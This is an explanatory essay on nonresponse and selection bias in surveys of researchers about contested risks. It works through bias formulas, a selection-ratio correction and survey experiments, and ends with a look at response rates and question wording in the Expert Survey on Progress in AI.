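# Nonresponse and Selection Bias in Surveys of Researchers about Contested Risks

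## Response rates, nonresponse bias and the formula that connects them

Nonresponse bias is the error in a survey result caused by differences between the people who answered and those who did not. It is a persistent problem for surveys of researchers. Governments, journalists and campaigners want to know what researchers think of the dangers they study, such as advanced AI, climate change, pandemics and financial crises. The usual way to find out is to email a questionnaire to thousands of researchers, and often most of them never reply.

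News reports have said, for example, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. But about one in six of the people invited to the surveys behind these reports answered, so the finding describes half of the respondents, or about a twelfth of those invited. The people who didn't answer may hold the same views, or they may be much less worried or more worried.

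The one-in-six figure alone is not enough to determine which of these is true, or even whether the headline is far off. We also need to know how answering the survey is correlated with being worried. Two short formulas connect the response rate and this correlation to the nonresponse bias.

### The terms

The target population is the group whose views the surveyors want to describe, such as everyone who does research on machine learning. Nobody has a list of that group, so surveyors work from a sampling frame, the list from which they invite people. For AI researchers, the frame is often a list of people who published papers at a few named conferences. The response rate is the share of eligible invitees who answered.

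A survey team can calculate its response rate in several ways. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, publishes the usual rules. Its *Standard Definitions* (2023) gives six versions of the rate, from the lowest to the highest, which differ in how they treat partly completed questionnaires and people who may not have been eligible. Suppose a team emails 1,000 researchers. Of these, 150 finish the questionnaire and another 30 complete part of it, while 100 of the emails go to addresses that may be dead. Dividing the finished questionnaires by the whole list gives a rate of 15%. Including the partial ones and dropping the doubtful addresses gives 20%. The team can honestly report either figure as long as it states which rule it used.

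Unit nonresponse means that an invited person does not take the survey. Item nonresponse means that a person takes it but skips a question or gives up before reaching it. A survey can have a lot of one and little of the other, but both affect the result for any single question. Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to be counted, as in open online polls, petitions and shows of hands at a conference. A petition has no list of invited people, so it has no response rate. A survey with a proper sampling frame and a low response rate falls between a random sample and a petition, and much of the argument about such surveys is over which of the two they resemble more.

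Nonresponse bias is often confused with other kinds of error, such as those caused by a badly chosen frame or by question wording. *Best Practices for Survey Research Reports Revisited* (Draugalis and Plaza, 2009) gives the example of a survey of community pharmacists that uses the state pharmacy association's membership roll when it should have used the state licensing board's roster. Pharmacists outside the association are never asked, so even a 100% response rate would not include them. A frame of conference authors similarly tends to miss engineers at companies that publish little. Question wording can also change the results, since the same researcher may give one number for "human extinction" and a higher one for "human extinction or permanent loss of control".

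The last source of error is chance. When surveyors hear from a random few hundred people out of many thousands, the result varies a little depending on which people were picked. The "margin of error" in newspaper reports usually covers only this variation, which shrinks as the number of respondents grows. Nonresponse bias does not shrink with more respondents, so a very large survey can have a tiny margin of error and still be wrong.

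### Two ways to write the bias

The simplest formula treats people as being of two fixed kinds, those who answer surveys and those who do not. The mean for everyone invited is then a blend of two means, the respondents' and the nonrespondents', each weighted by the size of its group. Subtract the blend from the respondents' mean and this is left:

bias = (share not answering) × (respondent mean − nonrespondent mean)

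Groves and Couper illustrate the formula in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* with household spending on clothes. Respondents report a mean of $201 for the quarter. If 95% of the sample respond and the other 5% spend $228 on average, the survey figure is $1.35 too low. If the nonrespondents spend $501, it is $15 too low. With a response rate of 60%, the same two gaps produce errors of $10.80 and $120. A survey with 60% response can therefore be more accurate than one with 95% response if its nonrespondents are more like its respondents ($10.80 off, compared with $15). Nobody can tell the $120 error from the $10.80 error by looking at the response rate, which is 60% in both cases.

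It is a bit crude to sort people into answerers and refusers for life. A researcher who ignores an email in the week of a conference deadline might well have answered it a month later. Survey statisticians therefore often give each person a probability of answering, and Groves and Couper compare the survey to a round of coin flips in which everybody's coin has a different weighting. On this view the expected result is an average of opinions in which each person counts in proportion to their probability of answering. Subtract the true mean from that average, and the bias comes out as:

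bias ≈ (covariance of answering probability and opinion) ÷ (average answering probability)

Covariance measures how far two things rise and fall together. Tourangeau (2021), in *Science and survey management*, splits it into three parts: the correlation between answering and opinion, the spread of the answering probabilities, and the spread of the opinions. If everyone has the same probability of answering, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, however small that probability is. The bias is also zero if people differ a lot in how readily they answer, but for reasons unrelated to the opinion in question, such as a full inbox or a new baby.

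The denominator, the average probability of answering, is the expected response rate. A lower rate increases the bias from a given covariance, but if the covariance is zero, the bias is zero at any response rate.

Bias can also differ between questions in the same survey, because two of Tourangeau's three parts change from one question to the next. A survey of AI researchers might be nearly right about which programming languages they use and badly wrong about how many of them fear extinction, even though the same people answered both questions.

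### An invented field of 10,000 researchers

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, and 3,000 of them (30%) are worried about some risk. A team emails a survey to all 10,000. The table gives the expected result under four assumptions about who answers.

| Chance that a worried researcher answers | Chance that an unworried researcher answers | Response rate | Worried respondents | Survey result | Error |
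|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 13% | 600 of 1,300 | 46% | +16 points |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 150 of 500 | 30% | none |
| 60% | 55% | 56.5% | 1,800 of 5,650 | 32% | +2 points |
| 10% | 20% | 17% | 300 of 1,700 | 18% | −12 points |

The survey with the lowest response rate, 5%, gives the right answer. It has only 500 respondents, so chance could easily move its estimate by four points either way, but the estimate isn't biased. The survey with a 13% response rate has more than twice as many respondents, yet its estimate is off by 16 points. A newspaper would report that estimate as 46% with a margin of error of about three points, and the true figure would be far outside that margin.

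Both formulas give the 16-point bias. In the 13% survey, 8,700 people did not respond, of whom 2,400, or 27.6%, are worried. Respondents and nonrespondents therefore differ by 46.2 − 27.6 = 18.6 points, and multiplying this by the 87% nonresponse rate gives 16.2 points. In the covariance formula, the covariance for two groups is the worried share times the unworried share times the difference in their chances of responding, or 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021. Dividing this by the average chance of responding, 0.13, gives 0.162, or 16.2 points.

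In both the survey with a 56.5% response rate and the one with a 13% response rate, 27.6% of nonrespondents are worried. The nonrespondents are therefore no more unusual in the survey with the lower rate. When very few people respond, the nonrespondents make up nearly the whole field, and the respondents are the unusual group. For such a survey, it can make more sense to ask what is unusual about the people who answered than about those who did not.

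In the last row of the table, the worried researchers answer half as often as the rest. The response rate is 17%, close to the 13% in the first row, but the error is in the opposite direction, so a reader can't infer the direction of the error from the response rate.

### The selection ratio

The selection ratio, *k*, is a worried researcher's probability of answering the survey divided by an unworried researcher's. It is 2 in the table's first row, 1 in the second, about 1.09 in the third and 0.5 in the last. If we knew *k*, we could calculate the true share of worried researchers from the survey result.

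Let *p* be the true share of worried people and *s* the share among respondents. If an unworried researcher answers with probability *a*, a worried one answers with probability *ka*. The survey then collects worried answers in proportion to *kap* and unworried ones in proportion to *a*(1 − *p*). The *a* cancels, which leaves

s = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

and, turned round to give the true share,

true share = s ÷ (s + k(1 − s))

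For the 13% survey, the correction gives 0.462 ÷ (0.462 + 2 × 0.538) = 0.30, which is the true share. The odds of being worried in the survey are *k* times the true odds, so the correction divides them by *k*.

The next table applies the correction to three possible survey results.

| Survey result | True share if k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% worried | 18% | 10% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
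| 50% worried | 67% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| 80% worried | 89% | 80% | 73% | 67% | 57% |

A finding that half of researchers are worried is about as sensitive to nonresponse bias as a finding can be. A fairly mild selection ratio of 1.5 would mean the true share is 40%, and a ratio of 3 would mean it is 25%. Lopsided results are less sensitive. If a survey reports a majority share *s* when the true split is even, the selection ratio *k* must equal *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). That is 1.5 for a reported 60%, 4 for 80% and 19 for 95%. In the last case, worried researchers would have to respond at nineteen times the rate of their colleagues, which is very hard to believe of any survey that did not recruit through a campaign group.

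The formula uses shares, but surveys about AI often publish a median probability of disaster. If the median answer is 10%, then half of the respondents gave 10% or more, so *s* = 50% if "worried" means "gave 10% or more". If worried people are twice as likely to answer as everyone else, only a third of the field is worried by this definition, and the true median is below 10%. How far below depends on how the remaining answers are distributed as well as on *k*.

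The correction does not use the overall response rate. Rates of 2% and 1% in the two groups distort a result just as much as rates of 60% and 30%. A high response rate does limit how large the selection ratio *k* can be, because no group can answer at more than 100%. In the invented field, suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 researchers reply. Even if all the worried researchers are among them, 5,000 of the 7,000 unworried ones must have replied too. The selection ratio is then 1.4 and the survey result is 37.5%, the highest possible with that many replies. With 1,300 replies, *k* has no upper limit, because all 1,300 could come from worried researchers.

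Researchers cannot calculate *k* from the survey data, because it depends on the opinions of people who did not respond. The formula is still useful because it turns a vague complaint about low response into a specific question about how large *k* is. A critic who thinks the true share is 25% when the survey result was 50% has to argue that *k* is 3, and a defender of the survey has to explain why it should be near 1.

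### How well response rates predict bias

For decades survey researchers treated the response rate as the main sign of a survey's quality. In *Issues Facing the Field*, Groves, Brick and colleagues (2008) observed that both their profession and the public had learned to do this, although the evidence was already against it. Much of that evidence came from Robert Groves, an American survey methodologist. In a 2006 article, he reviewed studies that had measured nonresponse bias in household surveys and found that bias was often present, but that the nonresponse rate poorly predicted its size.

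Groves and Emilia Peytcheva extended the exercise in 2008 to 59 surveys and 959 separate estimates. Each survey needed information about the people who did not answer, so that they could compare the figure for respondents with the figure for the full sample. They measured the absolute relative bias, which is the gap between the two figures divided by the full-sample figure. If 30% of the full sample has some trait and 33% of respondents have it, the absolute relative bias is 10%.

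Response rates were only weakly related to bias. In a later analysis of 955 of the 959 estimates, Tourangeau reports a correlation of −0.19 between a survey's response rate and the bias of its individual estimates. Higher response rates went with lower bias, as expected, but they account for less than 4% of the variation in bias.

Wagner (2017), in *Response Rates and Responsive Design*, reports hearing colleagues conclude that response rates do not matter and thinks they are mistaken, a view that a better analysis now supports. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalysed the data from Groves and Peytcheva, who had looked at estimates one at a time. Brick and Tourangeau also averaged the bias over all the estimates from each survey and compared the averages with the response rates. When they gave more weight to surveys that contributed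 more estimates, the correlations strengthened to between −0.40 and −0.55. Other weightings gave weaker correlations, some close to −0.2, so the exact strength is uncertain. Differences between surveys accounted for 21% to 40% of the variation in bias, and the rest was between questions within the same survey.

The covariance formula would lead us to expect this. A survey's response rate affects all its questions, so its effect appears in the average bias. Whether the answers to a particular question are badly biased depends on how its subject relates to people's decision to respond, and the response rate does not measure that relationship.

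The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes an experiment in which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran a five-day survey with a 25% response rate alongside a slower, more thorough one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by four to eight percentage points on the other seven. This is decent evidence that doubling the response rate often changes little, but it does not show what the half who did not respond even to the thorough survey would have said.

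Other comparisons used a firmer benchmark and found larger errors. The Belgian health survey, with 61% response, put the share of people in poor health 19% lower than the national census, which 96.5% of Belgians had answered. The best-known error is in estimates of volunteering. The National Research Council recounts that people who volunteer also answer surveys more readily, so surveys with low response rates overstate how many people volunteer. The same pattern holds among people of the same age, sex and education. Pew Research Center found that telephone polls overstated by about 16 percentage points the share of American adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organisation in the past year, though such polls did well on party loyalty and religious affiliation.

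A question about a contested risk could be like party loyalty in this respect or like volunteering. The 59 surveys don't show which, because they give only an average over many subjects. That average is reassuring only if there is no particular reason to think that the survey's subject influences who replies, and there may well be such a reason when a questionnaire about the future of AI is sent to people who build AI. There is also no register of AI researchers' private fears against which to check their answers, as there is a census for health.

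### Minimum response rates as a rule of quality

Some scientific journals will not publish a survey unless its response rate reaches a minimum, often 60%. The *American Journal of Pharmaceutical Education*, for which Draugalis and Plaza wrote, asked for 80% when authors wanted to generalise to all colleges of pharmacy and 50% to 60% for other work.

There is a respectable case for requiring a minimum response rate, and the strongest argument is arithmetic. Draugalis and Plaza consider a survey in which half of the respondents give a certain answer. With a 90% response rate, the true figure must lie between 45% and 55%, whatever the nonrespondents think. With a 10% response rate, it could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. A high response rate is thus the only protection that requires no assumptions about the people who did not reply. A minimum also gives researchers a reason to spend their money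 on getting a larger share of a smaller sample to reply. Draugalis and Plaza quote the survey methodologist Don Dillman on the choice between getting 350 replies from 1,000 people and getting 350 from 500. The second survey leaves 150 people unaccounted for instead of 650.

Their argument for the 80% figure is less convincing. They take it from a standard table of sample sizes, which requires 80 responses from a population of about 100 colleges. The table assumes that the respondents are a random draw. It gives the number needed to keep chance error small, but it can't show whether the 20 colleges that do not respond differ from the rest.

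A minimum response rate can also do harm. Interviewers who need to raise the rate will pursue the people most likely to agree, which adds more respondents like those they already have. The National Research Council cites research in which extraordinary efforts to recruit reluctant people may have increased the bias of some estimates. A strict 60% rule would also leave very few surveys of busy professionals to publish. Asch, in *Response rates to mail surveys published in medical journals*, found a mean response rate of 54% in published surveys of physicians, and rates have fallen since. *Eating disorders*, a study of Norwegian dentists with a 40% response rate, reports that about 35% of published surveys of American health care providers from 2005 to 2008 reached 60%, and none did in 2009.

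In practice, journals' rules on response rates are less strict than their reputation suggests. Carley-Baxter, Hill and colleagues (2009), in *Does Response Rate Matter?*, asked editors at 33 journals in the social sciences, health, education, marketing and statistics how they judged papers based on surveys. Almost 90% called the response rate somewhat or very important. None said their journal had a written minimum, and 13% mentioned an unwritten one. Journals with unwritten minimums had accepted surveys with response rates from 16% to 91%. Only 39 of the 91 eligible editors (43%) answered, and editors who care about survey methods may be over-represented among them. Medical journals' written rules seem to have been no stricter. *Reporting Guidelines for Survey Research* reviewed the instructions to authors of 165 medical journals and found that 154 gave no guidance on how to report a survey.

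Asch concluded that editors and readers should pay more attention to evidence of bias and less to response-rate thresholds. AAPOR's *Response Rates* (2022) similarly recommends that surveyors always publish the rate and that readers treat it with scepticism, because it does not reliably distinguish accurate results from inaccurate ones.

Under standards that the US Office of Management and Budget issued in 2006, a federal agency that expects a unit response rate below 80%, or an item response rate below 70%, must analyze nonresponse bias, but it may still publish. Under a similar standard, a team that heard from one in six AI researchers could publish too, but it would have to find out what it could about the researchers who didn't respond.

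## Why worry about a risk could raise or lower the chance of answering

The selection ratio *k* depends on why people answer surveys. Researchers who fear a technology might welcome a questionnaire about its dangers as a chance to warn the public, which would raise *k*. But they would lower *k* if they deleted the questionnaire because they thought headlines about the danger mostly advertise the technology.

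In *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation*, the survey methodologist Eleanor Singer proposed that people take part when they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs. The theory is hard to dispute, but it predicts little until we know which benefits and costs matter to whom. Singer had worked on that question earlier with Robert Groves and Amy Corning.

### Leverage-salience theory

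*Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (Groves, Singer and Corning, 2000) starts from the fact that the same request affects people differently. A request has several features, such as its topic, length, sponsor and payment, and each person gives each feature a positive or negative weight, called its leverage. A feature can only influence people who notice it, so its effect also depends on its salience, or how prominent it is in the request. A person in effect adds up the features, each weighted by its leverage and salience, and takes part if the total is above zero.

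The table applies this to two imaginary researchers, with invented numbers.

| Feature of the request | Worried researcher | Unworried researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, if the invitation names the risk | +4 | 0 |
| Topic, if the invitation only hints at the risk | +1 | 0 |
| Twenty minutes of work | −3 | −3 |
| University sponsor | +1 | +1 |
| **Total if the invitation names the risk** | **+2 (answers)** | **−2 (does not answer)** |
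| **Total if it only hints** | **−1 (does not answer)** | **−2 (does not answer)** |

Naming the risk persuades the worried researcher to answer but doesn't change the other's decision. If both are also offered a payment worth +3 to them, both answer whichever invitation they get, so the payment removes the bias that the topic had caused. Groves, Singer and Corning found a similar pattern when they tested the theory on cash and civic duty. A cash incentive had less effect on people whose community involvement already made them likely to take part.

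They concluded that serious error results when people who value a feature of the survey differently also differ on what the survey measures. This is the covariance formula with an explanation of why the covariance arises. A survey's length puts off worried and unworried researchers about equally, but a researcher's opinion of a risk may well affect how much they want to answer questions about it.

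### Reasons to answer or stay silent

| Reason | Whom it affects | Effect on the level of worry in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the topic | People who think about the risk a lot answer more | Up if most of them are worried, down if most are not |
| Wanting a warning heard | Worried people answer more | Up |
| Trust in a sponsor known for its concern about safety | Worried people answer more | Up |
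| Rejecting the premise of the questions | Sceptics answer less | Up |
| Belief that such surveys do harm | Some worried people answer less | Down |
| Fear for one's career | Worried people answer less where worry is unwelcome | Down |
| Expecting the survey to change nothing | Resigned worried people answer less | Down |
| Lack of time, seniority, employer rules | Busy, senior or restricted people answer less | None, unless these groups differ in opinion |

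Critics of AI surveys usually have the first four rows in mind. The three reasons worry could lower the chance of answering are just as easy to imagine. An engineer at an AI company may doubt that a survey is anonymous, and scientists who have seen colleagues harassed for speaking about a public danger have a further reason to keep quiet. Fear can also keep sceptics from answering, because they have something to lose in a department where nearly everyone is worried.

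Rejecting the premise of a question removes people from one end of the range of opinion. Asking for the probability that AI causes human extinction assumes that a number is a sensible answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI research, refused one questionnaire about machine intelligence because he thought it biased. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the largest of the AI surveys, because of how its questions were framed. A sceptic who rejects the premise may ignore the invitation or skip the question, while another may be glad to answer zero.

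Lack of time is probably the most common reason researchers don't answer surveys, and it tends to reduce the effect of the other reasons. If a researcher deletes every survey unread, their opinion about the risk can't affect whether they answer. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) compares the reasons for nonresponse that interviewers recorded in two American household surveys, in 1978 and 2008. Lack of interest was the most common reason in both, with lack of time close behind.

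Employer rules are harder to dismiss as a reason for nonresponse. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, and Iowa State University surveyed thousands of scientists in federal agencies. UCS's *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists* reports a response rate of 6.9%, against 15% to 20% in its earlier surveys. Some scientists wrote to check that the link was safe, and some agencies told staff they were free to take the survey on their own time. Such rules have nothing to do with any one scientist's opinions, but they still cause bias if the agencies or companies with the strictest rules employ people who are more or less worried than the rest of the field.

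### Experiments on the topic of a survey

The best evidence that a survey's topic affects who answers comes from Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*. They sampled five populations with known links to particular topics, and assigned people one of five survey topics and one of two incentive conditions. They expected people interested in the topic to cooperate more than others, and expected money to shrink the difference.

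People's odds of cooperating were roughly 40% higher for topics likely to interest them, judged by how they behaved when they first heard the introduction. Groves, Presser and Dipko suspected that they could have made the effect much larger by giving the topic more prominence. They also noted that the effect on the overall response rate was smaller, because many people don't respond for other reasons, such as being ill or out of reach. The effect was large in three populations but absent in a fourth, people who had given money to fringe political candidates. This last result counts somewhat against the expectation that committed campaigners will be especially keen to respond.

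Odds are the chance of answering divided by the chance of not answering. If 10% of uninterested people answer, odds 40% higher mean that about 13.5% of interested people do, a ratio of 1.35. If every worried researcher is interested in the risk and no unworried one is, *k* is also 1.35, and a survey result of 50% worried corresponds to a true share of 43%. In real fields, interest and worry match less closely. If 80% of worried researchers and 50% of unworried ones are interested, *k* falls to about 1.09 and the true share is 48%. An interest effect of the size found in 2004 would therefore call for only a small correction to most surveys of researchers, unless interest and worry nearly coincide or the invitation features the risk prominently.

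Groves and several colleagues tried to extend these results in 2006, but only one of their three attempts to affect response rates succeeded, according to Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues (2009) in *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error among Members*. In that one, the team mailed a survey about either "Birds, Bird-Watching, and Birding" or the design of indoor shopping malls to members of the American Birding Association, donors to the World Wildlife Fund and members of the general public. The birders responded at much higher rates than the other two groups when the topic was birds. Among the wildlife donors who replied, those who had received the bird survey were much more likely to say they had watched birds in the past year. Enclosing $2 weakened this link, as leverage-salience theory predicts.

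Nonresponse bias probably explains most of the donors' result. But the bird questionnaire had a large picture of a bird on its cover, and Tourangeau and colleagues point out that this is likely to have jogged people's memories. A donor who once stopped to look at a heron may count it as bird-watching in a survey about birds but forget it in a survey about malls. Changing the invitation can therefore change what people answer as well as who answers.

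*Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026) still cites this small group of studies for the claim that interest raises participation. The claim is probably right in general, but how strongly it applies to a given survey is much less certain, because the effect appeared in some populations and not in others.

### Experiments on the sponsor

People often suspect that a survey from an organisation with a known view will attract its supporters. Tourangeau and colleagues tested this on 3,000 members of two American web panels, whose views on gun control they knew from an earlier questionnaire. A month later, they invited everyone to a seemingly unrelated survey. They randomly assigned each person to one of three fictitious sponsors and one of two topics, "crime prevention" or "gun control policies".

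The sponsor made almost no difference to how many people answered. The response rate was 66.0% for the National Coalition of Gun Owners, 68.2% for the National Coalition for Victims of Gun Violence and 68.0% for the neutral National Center for the Study of Crime. Response rates for the two topics were also similar, at 67.8% and 67.0%. People who had earlier rated their assigned sponsor highly were not significantly more likely to reply. The promised length mattered slightly more. When told the survey would take five minutes, 69.9% of people answered, compared with 65.4% when told it would take twenty.

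The sponsor did influence some of the answers. Among people who thought the gun owners' group was the sponsor, those who liked the group best had moved furthest toward its position since answering a month before. Tourangeau and colleagues suggest that they were trying to help a sponsor they sympathised with. A safety-minded sponsor could similarly inflate reported worry even if it attracted no extra worried respondents.

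It is doubtful how far this carries over to researchers. Panel members have signed up to take surveys and receive a steady stream of them. The invitations came from the panel companies, as usual, so the sponsor's name was less prominent than it would be in an email from the sponsor. Everyone in the experiment had already answered one survey to which fewer than 15% of those invited had replied, so the people who care most about sponsors may have dropped out before the experiment began.

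### Experiments on scientists

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) warns that researchers who are more interested in a controversial issue, or at certain career stages, may be more likely to respond to surveys about it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Invitation appeals and STEM academic scientists research participation*. They ran six experiments on scientists in biology, geography, public health, and civil and environmental engineering at American research universities. In three, they varied how much the invitation revealed about the topic.

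| Subject of the survey | Response rate with no information on the topic | With some information | With detailed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' attitudes to surveys | 44.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |
| Vaccine hesitancy | 37.7% | 34.3% | 42.1% |
| Long-term effects of COVID-19 policies | 7.9% | 10.6% | not tested |

Describing the topic in detail cut replies to the survey about surveys by almost half. A description seems to have increased replies to the COVID-19 survey, although that difference is borderline statistically significant, and the differences in the vaccine survey could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues had predicted that less information would work better in all three surveys. They explain the mixed results by arguing that scientists want to hear more about a subject that is contested and affects them, but are put off by a long description of a less relevant one. This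 fits leverage-salience theory well, but they arrived at the explanation after seeing the results, and the three surveys also went to different groups of scientists.

Chen and colleagues compared only the number of replies, which is the main limitation of their work for assessing nonresponse bias. The description of the COVID-19 survey may have attracted mainly scientists who opposed the policies, mainly supporters, or both equally. In another of the six experiments, on women's reproductive health, the response rate was 9.5 percentage points higher when the invitation asked scientists to express their personal views than when it asked them to represent the scientific community. Many scientists evidently do not like to speak for their field, which makes it harder to treat their answers as the field's collective judgment.

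Money weakened the topic effect among wildlife donors but may be less useful with researchers. Stevens, Cleland and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating strategies to recruit health researchers to participate in online survey research*, invited 400 members of three American health research networks and randomly varied the appeals and rewards. Neither a $50 gift nor a $1,000 raffle significantly changed the chance of finishing the survey. A plea to help the investigator doubled the odds that a researcher opened the survey, but did not make those who had opened it more likely to finish. Stressing what participants themselves would gain raised the odds of finishing by about 80% among those who had opened it. Selection can therefore happen both when researchers decide to open a survey and when they decide to finish it, with different motives at each stage, and the final response rate alone doesn't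 separate the two.

### Selection on interest and selection on opinion

Interest in a risk differs from worry about it, though critics and defenders of surveys often treat them as the same. Four hypothetical researchers illustrate the difference. Ana is worried and vocal, and would put the probability of disaster at 30%. Ben is worried but keeps it to himself, and would say 20%. Carla thinks the idea is nonsense, often says so, and would answer 0%. Dev is indifferent and, if pressed, would say 10%. Their average is 15%.

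If only the vocal pair, Ana and Carla, answer, the average of 30% and 0% is still 15%, but the wider spread makes the field look more divided than it is. The share giving a probability of at least 10% also falls, from three of four to one of two. If Carla then refuses because she rejects the premise, only Ana answers and the result is 30%. If instead Ana's employer forbids her to reply and Carla answers, the result is 0%.

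The gun-control experiment hints at this widening. Of those who answered the second survey, 42% had earlier called themselves political moderates, compared with 47% of those who did not answer. The shares favouring gun control over gun rights were almost the same, at 60% and 61%. The evidence is weak because Tourangeau and colleagues made many such comparisons and found barely more significant differences than chance would produce.

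Across a whole field, the effect of interest in the topic depends on how many of the vocal researchers are worried. The next table shows two fields of 10,000 researchers, each with 3,000 who are worried and 3,000 who are vocal. In both fields, 30% of the vocal researchers and 10% of the others answer.

| | First field | Second field |
|---|---|---|
| Worried and vocal | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Worried and silent | 2,000 | 1,000 |
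| Dismissive and vocal | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Indifferent | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Response rate | 16% | 16% |
| Share of respondents who are worried | 31% | 44% |
| Selection ratio *k* | 1.06 | 1.8 |

Vocal people are three times as likely as others to answer in both fields, yet the first survey is almost exactly right and the second is 14 points too high. To show that a survey overstates worry, a critic therefore has to show both that interested people answer more and that they are more worried than the rest.

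Survey designers can get some evidence on that second point by asking respondents how much they have thought about the risk. If those who have thought about it a lot are more worried, the same link may exist across the whole field, so it does not by itself show that the survey attracted worried people. Thinking about a risk may make people worry, or the reverse. Suppose 4,000 researchers in a field have thought hard about a risk, and 2,000 of them are worried, while another 6,000 have not, and 1,000 of them are worried. If everyone answers at the same 10% rate, the survey will show the link clearly and still report the correct share of worried researchers, 30%.

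Bias appears only if thinking about the risk also makes people more likely to answer. If people who have thought hard about the risk answer at 20% and the others at 10%, the survey reports that 36% are worried. Surveyors cannot distinguish this case from the unbiased one using the answers alone, because in both cases half of the thoughtful respondents and a sixth of the others are worried. They would also need to know how many people in the whole field have thought hard about the risk. Selection can also create or exaggerate the link between thinking about the risk and worrying about it. If sceptics who have thought a lot about the risk tend to throw the questionnaire away, the survey will make thoughtful researchers look more worried than they are.

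### An experiment that could show selection on opinion

A survey team could test for selection by randomly assigning people on the same list to receive one of two invitations. One would name the risk, for example by asking for views on whether AI could cause human extinction. The other would be vague about the subject, as the ESPAI's invitation is, and ask for views on the future of the field. The sponsor, length, payment, reminders and questions would be identical. If naming the risk attracts worried people, respondents to the first invitation should be more worried than respondents to the second. If it mainly attracts vocal people on both sides, the first group's answers should be more spread out.

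A simple comparison of answers would not be enough, because the invitation might change what people say, as the bird and gun studies show. The remedy is to learn something about people's opinions beforehand, as Tourangeau and colleagues did with an earlier questionnaire. In a survey of researchers, a team could also check whether people on the list had signed open letters or published on the risk, and compare their response rates to each invitation. This would identify vocal researchers on both sides better than people like Ben.

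The experiment would have to be large. With 10,000 invitations and a 15% response rate, each version would get 750 replies. The team could then reliably detect a difference of about seven points but would probably miss a smaller one. A difference of 50% worried against 57%, for example, would mean that naming the risk had raised *k* by about a third.

Even a clear result would show only how much *k* differs between the two invitations. If worried researchers recognised the sponsor and were 1.5 times as likely as others to answer either version, both versions would produce the same results, and both would overstate how worried researchers are.

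## Who answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the ESPAI four times under its lead researcher, Katja Grace. Each time, it emailed people who had recently published at leading machine learning venues to ask when AI would reach various milestones and how good or bad the consequences would be.

| Round | People invited | Number contacted | Number who answered | Response rate |
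|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at those two conferences, three others and a journal | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The main account of the next two rounds is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which appeared in a journal in October 2025. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) posted a preprint under the same title almost two years earlier.

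The 2024 ESPAI results are long overdue. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) posted *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, to ask for recent surveys. Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon, and she said the same in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote in October 2025 to answer critics of the survey. Neither those results nor a newer round seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the latest ESPAI figures describe what some researchers thought in October 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then.

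The 15% response rate for 2023 is based on everyone who answered at least one question and excludes 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed. Counting only the 2,650 people who finished gives 14%, and dividing all respondents by the roughly 21,800 names AI Impacts started with gives 13%. The definition matters more for 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents finished. Counting only those lowers the rate from 17% to under 13%.

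Grace and colleagues think a 15% response rate is normal for a survey sent to so many people. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similarly large survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons are fair, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

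### The questions about extinction

Respondents in 2023 saw two questions that mentioned extinction. For the first, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second question came near the end of the survey and had three versions, of which each respondent got one.

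| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction question, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Extinction question, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| Extinction question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction fits the third row best. The question in that row covers only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so its probability should be no higher than the one in the second row, but respondents gave it higher numbers. Differences in wording moved the share giving 10% or more by up to 13 points among people who had all agreed to take the same survey. Nonresponse bias is a further source of error.

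### Attempts to prevent selection

AI Impacts tried to keep researchers' opinions from affecting whether they answered. It sent each researcher a private link instead of letting people pass the survey around, and its emails described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". It announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders, and paid each respondent $50, or donated the same amount to charity, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes.

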